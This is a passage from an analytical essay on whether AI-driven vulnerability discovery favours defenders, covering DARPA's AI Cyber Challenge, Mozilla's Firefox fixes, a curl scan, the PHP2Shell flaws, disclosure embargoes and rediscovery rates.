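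Defenders still have an advantage despite the theorem, because they choose what code to write. The programmer who gets a false alarm about $x - x$ can write 0 instead. Many programming languages already accept some false alarms through type systems, which reject programs that mix up kinds of data, along with a few harmless ones. *Software is infrastructure* reports that in practice this doesn't make the languages less useful. Spring would go further by restricting the input formats that programs accept to simple grammars that a computer can check completely, and would consider replacing general-purpose languages, or even chips, with less powerful ones. He expects this to make the number of implementation vulnerabilities finite, so that verification could eliminate them all, but he also expects it to take an enormous amount of work. That work would have to include the software people already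 depend on, such as Firefox, which has more than 44 million lines of code.

Under the theorem, attackers can't have a perfect detector either. This limits them less than it limits defenders, because an attacker needs only one violation and can confirm it by watching it happen, whereas a defender wants to know that there are none. But a rogue has time for only a limited number of search steps, and a defender who had carried out the same steps first would have found everything the rogue finds. Computability theory doesn't rule this out, so the middle claim, that defenders can find whatever a given rogue would find, depends on resources and on how much the two searches overlap.

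Spring also leaves open whether defenders could make the next vulnerability cost more to find than it is worth. He suspects that the market would make this harder, because if fewer people search, fewer vulnerabilities come up for sale, and the price rises until searching is profitable again.

### Violations of a policy nobody has stated

Every proof and search so far has started from a known policy. The construction of T, for example, assumes that somebody has already forbidden one address. Without that decision, T merely writes a zero, which is not a vulnerability.

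Real policies are rarely so clear. Spring gives the example of a DNS server, which looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Accepting queries from anyone on the internet is intended if the owner runs the server as a public service, but it's a vulnerability if the server is meant for one office. The software and its behaviour are identical in both cases, so no analysis of the code could tell them apart.

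*Defining Information Security* argues that the security profession's general-purpose policy, which is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, misclassifies some systems. A time-lock protects a safe by making the contents unavailable, even to their owner, so by the standard definition it makes the safe less secure. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* takes a more formal approach, comparing what a program does with the machine its author intended to build. But *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) describes unintended behaviour that his definition of an exploit leaves out, because the program never enters a state that the intended machine doesn't have. Any such definition also requires someone to state what the author intended.

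A program can also follow its specification exactly and still be unsafe because the specification is bad. Spring cites researchers who found vulnerabilities or ambiguities in the specifications of PDF files and industrial control protocols. He leaves design flaws out of his analysis, so they would remain even after the switch to simpler languages and chips. A specification can also omit something important, as most did with secrets leaking through hardware timing.

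Even a tool that ran every possible request would not flag the wholesaler's missing check unless someone had given it the rule that customers may see only their own orders. An AI model reading the code could probably guess that rule, since most shops keep their customers' orders private. It would have more trouble if two restaurants with the same owner had separate accounts and one could see the other's orders. That might be a vulnerability or a feature the owner had asked for, and the wholesaler would have to say which.

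## What have AI searches found, and is the supply of vulnerabilities running out?

AI systems have mostly searched for unmistakable flaws, such as one that lets a web page overwrite a browser's memory, and since 2025 they have found a great many. Unlike the restaurant's shared orders, these can be recognised as flaws without asking the owner. The large number of finds could mean that defenders are using up the supply, or only that the supply is large. To tell which, we need to know how many flaws there were to begin with. Nobody knows that for ordinary software, but the organisers of one contest did because they had planted the flaws themselves.

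### A contest with a known number of flaws

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers used real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old bugs, so that no AI model could have seen them in its training data. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, reports that seven systems ran unattended for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing.

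The systems analysed 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 of the 63 (68 per cent). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, which would make the shares 77 and 61 per cent, and later corrected it. The corrected announcement still wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that teams identified; they patched 80 per cent of those. At the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. The average cost was about $152 per competition task, but a system could finish a task without finding a vulnerability, so this is not the cost per vulnerability.

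Nine of the 63 planted flaws were not found by any of the seven systems. To see how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours for each entry point that led to a flaw. It found 34. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly, it seems, because language models can read code and work out what input it expects. If the systems found 54 flaws in all, they must have missed two that the fuzzer found and seven that it also missed.

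Ordinary engineering failures explain many of the misses on easy flaws. One planted bug crashed its program only on the second run, so any system that checked its finds with a single run discarded it. Building Wireshark filled some systems' disks. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the contest, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

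Two of the remaining misses were flaws in curl, a program for transferring data over the internet. They lay behind cryptographic transformations that the language models kept calculating incorrectly. Others were in PDFBox, where a single entry point led to six flaws, four that made the program hang and two that made it run out of memory. A search that reaches the shallowest of these keeps hanging there and never reaches the ones behind it. A defender could repair the first flaw and then search again, but no team tried this during the contest. When flaws hide one another like this, the number of new finds can rise after a repair, even though fewer flaws remain.

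Under the formula for independent searches, an attacker facing 86 per cent coverage would have to make seven discoveries for each one that the defenders had missed. That is a considerable obstacle, but it applies to an easier kind of flaw to find, because the organisers supplied the entry points for testing and every scored flaw produced a visible failure when an input reached it. The wholesaler's missing check would not have qualified. It also took seven systems together to find the 54 flaws, and a maintainer who ran only one of them would have found fewer.

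The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, in ten projects. The total number of such flaws is unknown, so neither count shows what fraction the systems found.

Patches also don't always remove the flaw. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws, and two people reviewed the patches it wrote. Twenty of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Some stopped the crash but left the underlying defect, which a later search could find by another route.

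### Firefox's record April

Mozilla's engineers and outside researchers have tested Firefox for more than two decades, so if any large program was running short of flaws before AI search, it should have been Firefox.

In early 2026, Anthropic researchers used the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs, starting with the part that runs JavaScript. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs. Many of the minor bugs were of the kind fuzzing normally finds, but some were kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had not found before. Mozilla concluded that widely used software probably contained a substantial backlog of bugs that had only now become discoverable.

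Mozilla then built its own search system, described in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The system points a model at one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test that demonstrates it. Earlier AI audits of Firefox produced too many false alarms to be practical, but this model can run its test, which eliminates most false alarms before a person sees them. Many copies of the model work in parallel on different files, which Mozilla selects using both human judgment and automated signals.

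Mozilla used an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150 in April. It rated 180 of them high-severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla does not usually check whether an attacker could turn such a bug into a working exploit, and one bug is seldom enough to take over Firefox because the browser has layered defences.

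The jump from 22 to 271 must be partly due to the new model being better, but Mozilla credits its improved methods equally, and its own system had already found many vulnerabilities with the older model. The searches also covered different amounts of the browser.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) puts the monthly average for 2025 at 21.5. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found another 111, about a third of those 111 by fuzzing and other older techniques. One of the bugs had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20. Fuzzers had missed another for years, though triggering it took only a tiny test page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit field.

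If the April search mostly cleared an old backlog, fixes should have fallen afterwards. Later figures are hard to compare because Mozilla used to bundle the bugs its own staff found into a few catalogue entries. Three entries for Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Cybersecurity Help's 16 June bulletin, *SB2026061653* (2026), lists 42 Firefox vulnerabilities but probably counts each bundle once. For Firefox 153 in July, Mozilla (2026) listed 60 single entries and three bundles of unstated size. Most of the single entries came from outside reporters, and there were more of them in this one release than outsiders had reported in all of April.

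In October, Mozilla began publishing a separate entry for every bug (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). It had also sped up its releases in September, so each release now covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) caution in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that counts of catalogue entries alone do not reliably measure security.

The best recent figure is 167 security fixes in a single release at the end of October, reported in TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). The headline credits OpenAI's tools with all of them. OpenAI claims only 81 for its GPT-6 Cyber model, found since April, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

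| Period or release | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 | All security fixes |
| February and March 2026, each | 60–70 | All security fixes |
| April 2026 | 423 | All security fixes |
| 16 June 2026 | 42 | Catalogue entries, probably with bundles |
| Firefox 153, July 2026 | 63 | 60 single entries and three bundles |
| Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | Fixes in one release |

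Mozilla fixed at least 167 security bugs in October, about eight times the 2025 average, and more if Firefox 158, released the same month, is included. The total may well have been below April's, but six months after that large round of fixes, it was still far above its old level. Security fixes took up 27 per cent of Firefox engineers' effort in November, against about 10 per cent a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, a Taiwanese news report that draws on foreign coverage. The same report says that Google fixed a record 429 vulnerabilities in Chrome in June.

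These numbers don't show whether the supply is running out, because the search has grown too, with newer models, a second AI company and more outside researchers. More searching can turn up record numbers of vulnerabilities even while the supply shrinks. A falling count would be evidence of depletion only if the amount and quality of searching had stayed about the same, and in 2026 neither did.

### One vulnerability in curl

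curl runs in more than twenty billion installations, and its developers had used AI tools on it heavily before Mythos arrived. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that earlier tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of curl for him. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After a few hours' work, Stenberg's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug.

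This looks like depletion, since a newer and supposedly stronger model found little in code that other tools had already cleaned. Stenberg thinks the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that new ones are slowly getting harder to find. The report also described about twenty bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. The earlier tools had found far more, but over most of a year rather than in a single scan.

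The contrast with Firefox is smaller than it seems, however, because curl is a much smaller program. Firefox has about 44 million lines of code, roughly 250 times as many as the curl scan covered. Mythos found about six vulnerabilities per million lines in each program, with 271 in Firefox and one in curl. One find is too few for a reliable rate, and Mozilla aimed its search at selected files, so the match is partly luck. Still, the difference in raw counts is poor evidence that the earlier tools had already found nearly all of curl's vulnerabilities.

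The low number also reflects how curl is written. The Mythos report on curl found no memory errors, and attributes this to protective routines that curl's developers use throughout the code, such as buffers with a fixed maximum size. The developers had removed whole classes of vulnerability by design, as Anderson's compiler would have done for Brian.

Stenberg doesn't think the work is over. More reports from outside researchers arrived while he was drafting his post. He wants to keep scanning curl with Mythos and other models until they stop finding new problems, which would be a much better test of depletion than any single scan.

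### Finite, but how many?

Mozilla bases its confidence on how people build software. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that engineers divide a program like Firefox into modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct. The program is complex, but not arbitrarily complex, and people should be able to understand its defects. Mozilla has so far seen no kind of vulnerability that skilled humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot. Attackers used to benefit from the gap between what experts and tools could find, because they could pay an expert to spend months on one bug that no tool would reveal. That work is wasted if tools reveal everything the expert could.

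Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, has gone further, saying that automated techniques now cover, "as far as we can tell, the full space of vulnerability-inducing bugs" (quoted in Jacobs, *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150*).

An AI that can find every kind of bug has not necessarily found every bug. Mozilla acknowledged in May that it had not found all of Firefox's latent bugs. At that point, its searches still concentrated on selected parts of the code.

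Mozilla also reports that it has not seen a bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and Stenberg says that AI tools find new instances of familiar errors. These reports are consistent with stranger bugs not existing, but also with current models being unable to find them. Modules keep each part of a program comprehensible, but they do less to make the interactions between parts comprehensible. The 15-year-old Firefox bug depended on edge cases in distant parts of the browser, which a model had to combine in exactly the right way.

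Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability discovery, is pessimistic about exhausting the supply. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, he argues that each better tool makes some undiscoverable bugs discoverable and "exposes a new tail behind it". He points out that years of fuzzing did not find every bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, and that different analysis engines run on the same code produce lists of bugs that barely overlap. Low overlap usually means that many bugs remain.

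Vlcek's main evidence is the price of exploits. The top price brokers offered rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now between $7 million and $9 million. He argues that if AI had made discovery cheap, the extra supply would have pushed prices down.

But rising prices could equally be a sign of depletion, since scarcity makes things more expensive. Browser makers also spent years trying to make exploits expensive. The top prices are for complete working attacks on smartphones, which may combine several vulnerabilities, so they partly reflect how well phone makers have layered their defences. Governments may also want exploits more than they did in 2016. Vlcek has an interest in the conclusion that customers need a better search engine than everyone else's.

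Even he calls the total number of bugs "clearly finite", so he agrees with Mozilla's slogan on that point. They disagree about how long it will take to find them all, which depends on how many are very hard to find.

### What twice as many machines can find

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how quickly a search for bugs slows down. They used data from fuzzing runs on almost three hundred open-source programs, totalling more than four years of processor time, to examine the effect of generating inputs faster with the same fuzzer. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. Each further bug might require another doubling, in which case ten further bugs would take about a thousand times as many machines.

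The reason is easiest to see from their formula. If each random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $S$ bugs, the expected number found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{S}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^n\bigr].$$

Suppose a program has ten bugs that each appear on one input in a thousand, ten that each appear on one in ten thousand, ten that each appear on one in a hundred thousand, and so on. Each tenfold increase in the number of inputs tested then uncovers about ten more bugs. This is the same pattern as Anderson's $k/t$ law, and it lasts as long as there are more bugs at the next level of difficulty.

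Böhme and Falk's result is stronger on code coverage than on vulnerabilities, because most of their data measures how much of a program the fuzzer reached, and only 25 of the programs came with known vulnerabilities that they could count. They simulated thousands of machines by compressing the timings of ordinary runs, which assumes that machines share work perfectly and so understates the computing power needed. One program, a library for reading structured documents called libxml2, departed from the pattern. Its rate of discovery suddenly rose partway through, then settled into a second steady phase.

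Böhme and Falk's law is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete list of vulnerabilities, but better news for a defender who only wants to stay ahead of a rogue, because the rogue also needs exponentially more machines to find more bugs. In their example, Google runs a fuzzer on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes five critical bugs. An attacker who runs the same setup for a month on 250 million machines, a hundred times as many, would find no more than five bugs that Google missed, and a rogue has fewer machines than Google.

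All of this assumes the fuzzer stays the same, but a new AI model changes the probability of finding each bug. If a program misbehaves only when four particular bytes have one exact value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries, while a model that reads the code can supply the value immediately. In DARPA's contest, the systems found flaws behind text patterns, compressed data and file formats that the ordinary fuzzer had not got past. A better model can find bugs like these, which the same fuzzer would miss even with any realistic number of extra machines.

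The law may still apply to each model separately. A model that searches the same file repeatedly will tend to find the easy bugs first, and there is no obvious reason why later ones wouldn't take steadily more searching to find. If so, each new model would bring a burst of easy discoveries followed by a long slow stretch. The spring of 2026 looks like such a burst for Firefox, and curl may have been in the slow stretch after its own burst. The underlying disagreement between Mozilla and Vlcek is over whether the bursts get smaller from one model to the next, and there have been too few to tell.

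### Old bugs and new code

Security researchers tried to settle whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out well before AI search. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers pay unusual attention to security, over seven and a half years. They traced each reported vulnerability back to the version that introduced it, so they could separate old vulnerabilities from new ones. About 62 per cent had been there from the start of the study, and people reported these less often over time. The supply in old code was shrinking, though slowly, since half of the old vulnerabilities that were found had survived for at least 2.6 years.

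Their result supports depletion, but only for the tools and people of that period. Discoveries of old Firefox bugs might have shown a similar decline in 2025, before a new kind of search found hundreds of them. Testing depletion under AI search would require repeating the study with the same model and checking whether it finds fewer vulnerabilities in unchanged code from one scan to the next.

In 2014 Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, and the security analyst Dan Geer took up the question in a speech that year. Geer proposed that the US government buy every vulnerability on the market at a price nobody could match, and publish them so that vendors could fix them. The plan makes sense only if vulnerabilities are sparse enough that each purchase noticeably reduces the number left.

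AI search makes the density of vulnerabilities less of an obstacle, because defenders no longer remove them one at a time. The 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos found in Firefox would be about 4.5 per cent of the total if there were 6,000 at the start of April 2026, and almost half if there were 600. Even with 6,000, a few more such months would make a real difference. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, assuming they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

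Programmers keep adding new bugs, and AI could make that worse. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that as AI writes more code, the code could become too complex for people to understand, and that bugs might then grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla's argument would then fail, because it depends on people being able to understand the program. Mozilla says developers must keep critical software comprehensible, which is sound advice, but it can't enforce this outside its own projects.

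But AI search seems particularly good at checking new code. DARPA's contestants found 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer missed, and 15 of them were in challenges that showed the system exactly which lines had changed. Mozilla plans to scan every change to Firefox as it arrives, and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. curl's developers already have AI tools review proposed changes alongside human reviewers. Stenberg says the reviews help the developers avoid adding bugs, but that they still add some.

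## Do attackers and defenders find the same vulnerabilities?

Mozilla's record number of fixes in April made Firefox safer against a given attacker only if they covered bugs that attacker had found or would have found. The value of a defensive search therefore depends on rediscovery, where two parties independently find the same vulnerability. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more overlap between the attacker's and defender's searches helps the defender, but the amount of overlap has to be measured.

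### Rescorla's case against looking

Rescorla's 2005 paper compares two possible histories of one bug. In one, a defender finds it and publishes a fix, and attackers who read the announcement break into machines whose owners haven't installed the fix yet. In the other, no defender looks. The bug then does harm only if an attacker finds it, but that attacker can use it secretly until somebody notices, and the same public rush follows. Call the harm done in the public phase $C_{pub}$, the harm done in the secret phase $C_{priv}$, and the probability that an attacker would have found the bug $p$. Leaving aside the cost of the search itself, looking is worthwhile if

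$$C_{pub} < p\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}).$$

If the secret phase does four times as much harm as the public one, $p$ has to be above 20 per cent. Rescorla thought $p$ was probably low. He found no clear sign in the vulnerability records of the time that years of bug hunting were using up the supply of bugs, and a large supply makes rediscovery unlikely. If no attacker would have found a bug, publishing a fix only reveals it to attackers.

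The argument depends heavily on the ratio of the two harms. If a rogue could do a hundred times as much damage in secret as ordinary criminals do after an announcement, looking for bugs is worthwhile once $p$ passes about 1 per cent. A bug can also sit in a program for many years, and $p$ has to cover that whole period.

### Two measurements from 2017

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research institute, uses rare data from the attacking side. A private group that develops exploits let them study more than 200 of its zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying vulnerabilities outsiders had since found and made public. Outsiders did this for about 5.7 per cent of the stockpile in a typical year, less than 1 per cent over 90 days, and 40 per cent over the whole fourteen years. A vulnerability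 stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris instead used defenders' records for *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and counted those that more than one party had reported. Between 15 and 20 per cent had at least two independent finders within a year. For Android, the share was 13.9 per cent within 60 days and 20 per cent within 90, compared with less than 1 per cent in RAND's study.

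Most of this gap probably comes from what each team counted. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied bugs that people had reported to vendors, often for a reward. Those people search the same popular programs with similar tools, so they tend to find the same easier bugs. The group that supplied RAND had picked bugs good enough to build an exploit on, and it had good reason to prefer ones that would stay secret. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if it became public. If a foreign intelligence agency found the same bug and kept it secret, RAND would have counted that bug as not rediscovered.

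RAND's figure is the more relevant of the two for the race against a rogue, because it measures how much of an attacker's collection the rest of the world finds. Each year, about 94 per cent of the collection remained undiscovered by others. Suppose attackers rediscovered defenders' finds equally rarely. Over one year, Rescorla's inequality would then favour looking for vulnerabilities only if the secret phase did more than 16 times the harm of the public phase. Over fourteen years, the threshold would fall to one and a half times.

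### Duplicate reports in 2026

Both measurements predate capable AI search, and maintainers now describe something different. Willy Tarreau, who works on the security list for the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) in April that the list used to get two or three reports a week. That rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year because of worthless AI-written reports. Since the start of 2026 it has been five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau also said the list was getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before, with the same bug reported by two people using different, or perhaps only slightly different, tools.

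Later that month, Clemens Lang (2026) of Red Hat reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a security mailing list discussion, that several groups using language models were independently finding the same issue while it was still secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior Linux kernel maintainer, replied that duplicate reports of kernel bugs were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

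Some of this would happen even if nobody's tools had become more alike. If $n$ reports come at random from a pool of $N$ equally findable bugs, the expected number of matching pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2N}.$$

Three reports a week make three pairs that could match, while fifty make 1,225. If seven of those 1,225 pairs matched each week, or one a day, the pool would contain only 175 bugs. With a pool that size, three reports a week would produce about one match a year, so it isn't surprising that Tarreau had never seen one.

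But 175 is implausibly few for the whole kernel. It has around 40 million lines of code, so the old rule of thumb of one serious bug per 3,000 lines implies more than 13,000. The reporters are probably clustering on a small share of these bugs. Some bugs may be much easier to find than others, in which case a rogue would find them too. The reporters may also be reading the same blog posts and pointing their tools at the same files, which a rogue needn't do.

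Tarreau, Lang and Kroah-Hartman are well placed to notice duplicates, but none of them gives a rate. Nobody seems to have published a duplicate rate for AI search to compare with the 2017 figures, though the maintainers' inboxes presumably contain the data to calculate one.

### The PHP flaws

The best-known case of apparent AI rediscovery concerns PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The newsletter AI Central (2026) reports that the security firm Calif found them in August using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the Google-owned security firm Wiz found them independently days later using Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If separate teams using rival companies' models really found the same flaws within days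 of each other, an attacker using AI might well find them too.

Other accounts complicate the case considerably. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners* (2026) both report that Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol as well as Gemini. Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) describes Wiz as a participant in Patch the Planet, the OpenAI programme under which Calif was working.

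Wiz may not have found the same flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), OpenAI credits Wiz with "an additional vulnerability", which would not be a rediscovery. But The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), summarising an article in WIRED, reports that OpenAI and Wiz each found the flaws independently after Calif.

The dates conflict too. Infobae reports that Calif had its first working method on 1 August, two days after its audit began. OpenAI dates Calif's discovery to 11 August and its own researchers' discovery to later that day. If Infobae's date is right, people in the same programme could have shared the finding during the ten days before OpenAI's researchers made their discovery.

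The teams may also have started from the same clue, which often leads people to the same bug whichever model they use. Infobae traces the problem to a public warning by the researcher Stefan Esser in 2004. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a PHP developer spotted one of the two flaws again in 2024. Someone suggested a possible attack, but nobody found a concrete way to carry it out. In ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), the consultant Daniel Card says that a person at Calif decided where the model should look, building on the 2004 bug.

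AI mainly contributed the exploit. An attacker had to make the server run out of memory at exactly the right moment, which meant trying many combinations, and models are good at that kind of trial and error. Defenders had left the flaw alone because nobody could exploit it, but with AI it became exploitable within days or weeks. Calif's Ryan Austin told reporters that the firm had not needed an AI system closed to the public, so an attacker who took Esser's warning seriously could have done the same work.

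An attacker may have independently found the PHP2Shell flaws that defenders were already repairing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), a decoy server run by Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before any known leak. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about them. By then researchers, PHP's maintainers, hosting companies and government agencies had been working on the repair for two months, so an undetected leak is at least as likely as a rediscovery.

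### Whether to keep an AI find secret

The PHP repair took place under an embargo, an agreement to keep a vulnerability secret until a fix is ready. An embargo works only if nobody hostile finds the same bug in the meantime. The risk that somebody will is below 1 per cent over 90 days by RAND's figures, but one in five by the Android figures. If AI search raised that risk to 10 per cent a week, a ten-week embargo, about as long as PHP's, would fail 65 per cent of the time.

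When discovery is correlated, a bug that defenders fix is more likely to be one that an attacker would have used, which answers Rescorla. But attackers are also more likely to know already about the bugs that defenders have found but not fixed. In the discussion that Lang joined, one participant was tempted to give up embargoes for anything found with a language model. Another, Jacob Bachmeyer, agreed that people should treat such bugs as publicly known, since anyone who asks a model a similar question will get a similar answer.

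That goes too far as a description of PHP. Two groups of defenders, in 2004 and in 2024, knew about a weakness in PHP but could not exploit it, and Austin cautions that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". A bug that one or two attackers might have is also less dangerous to most websites than one that every attacker has just read about. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the PHP announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Some of those requests may have been harmless checks. In the traffic described in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026), about a third of the requests from tools named after the flaws were labeled as defensive by their senders.

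Secrecy also gave defenders time to prepare. Cloudflare had firewall rules running about nine hours before the announcement. The flaws' catalogue numbers leaked on 20 October, but the PHP Foundation still waited until the next day to announce the flaws because the organisations that distribute PHP were packaging the fix. Without those packages, many users would have had no easy way to install it.

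Chainguard, a company that supplies secured software, broke the embargo by publishing versions containing the fix more than six hours early, which let attackers study the fix. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already exploiting the flaws, though he conceded that the amount of evidence needed to break an embargo is a grey area. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports of exploitation do not hold up and that Lorenc made the wrong decision.

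Fastly's logs partly support Lorenc, because they show tools named after the flaws scanning websites almost four hours before Chainguard's release. But scanning a website is not the same as breaking into it, and Amazon could not say whether the early attempts it saw would have worked on real systems.

Short disclosure embargoes seem the sensible compromise for ordinary software. They help less where a single attacker could cause a catastrophe, because keeping a vulnerability from thousands of petty criminals doesn't help if that attacker already knows about it. In that case, defenders have to assume the attacker knows about each unfixed vulnerability they find, and either fix it quickly or shut off the exposed part of the system.

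### Would a rogue look somewhere else?

The duplicates that maintainers count come from people who report the bugs they find. A rogue doesn't report its bugs, and nobody knows whether they would match the reported ones. If a rogue found 100 bugs and defenders had already fixed 90 of them, the rogue would still have ten. The middle claim, that defenders can find whatever a given rogue would find, requires the number left over to be zero, and a count of duplicates doesn't put an upper limit on that number.

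Attackers will probably find some vulnerabilities that defenders miss. Anderson noted that testers with different aims find different bugs, and in the PHP case a person's choice of where to look seems to have mattered a good deal. A rogue could also deliberately avoid the bugs that defenders find, by running the same public model they use, assuming they already have everything it turns up, and searching code where it finds nothing. This would be difficult, because the bugs left after an easy search are mostly hard to find, and defenders may have better models that the rogue cannot get. But only the attacker has this option, because it needs only a single bug.

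A controlled comparison could at least show how much the choice of model and instructions affects which bugs are found. Researchers could take one old version of a program, run models from several companies on it with different prompts and goals, and record which bugs each search finds. Two AI searches of the video library FFmpeg came close to such a test in 2026. AI Central reports that an agent built by the start-up depthfirst found 21 unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg's 1.5 million lines of code for about $1,000, and that Anthropic's Mythos had separately found a 16-year-old flaw there for roughly ten times as much. AI Central doesn't report whether depthfirst's agent could also find the flaw Mythos found, so we can't tell how much the two searches overlap.

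Evidence about real attackers would be better still. Researchers could repeat RAND's study with an old stockpile of exploits, running current models on the software as it was then and counting how many of the hidden vulnerabilities they find. Whenever someone catches a zero-day in use, vendors could also check whether the bug was already in their own queue and whether a model given the code finds it without being told. They would have plenty of cases to check. According to AI Central, Google's threat analysts counted an average of eleven exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from eight in 2025, with 22 in August alone. The sample would still be biased towards careless attackers, since it would exclude those whose exploits nobody has noticed.

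## What head start does the defender have in the search?

If a rogue and a defender would both find a given bug, the defender has to find it first. Defenders know their own systems from the inside, may get the strongest AI models earlier, and together have more computing power than a rogue. Each advantage could give them a head start, though none is guaranteed.

### Knowing the system from inside

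A software company has its product's source code, design documents, debugging versions, test equipment, private bug reports and logs of past attacks. An attacker may have only the finished program. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson asked how much difference access to the source code makes.

He supposed that working without the source makes each bug $\lambda$ times harder to find, and cited an estimate that $\lambda$ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. By the $k/t$ law, if the testers had the source during their $t$ hours of testing and the attacker doesn't, the attacker sees a failure rate of only $k/(\lambda t)$. But if the testers didn't have the source either, their work was equivalent to only $t/\lambda$ hours with it, and the rate is

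$$\frac{k}{\lambda \times (t/\lambda)} = \frac{k}{t}.$$

The two $\lambda$s cancel, so opening the source helps attackers and defenders equally. This assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, and that testers find them at random and fix them immediately.

The theorem compares a program open to both sides with one closed to both. If only the defender has the source, the attacker gets no equal benefit to offset the defender's. In the earlier example with $k$ at 1,000, Paddy expected to find about 95 bugs when Brian had ten times his hours. If $\lambda$ is 4 and only Brian has the source, Paddy can expect to find about 25. Anderson didn't think companies would keep much of this advantage, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the source soon do far more testing than a few dozen paid staff who have it. AI search could change that,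 since a company can run as many copies of a model on its source code as it can pay for.

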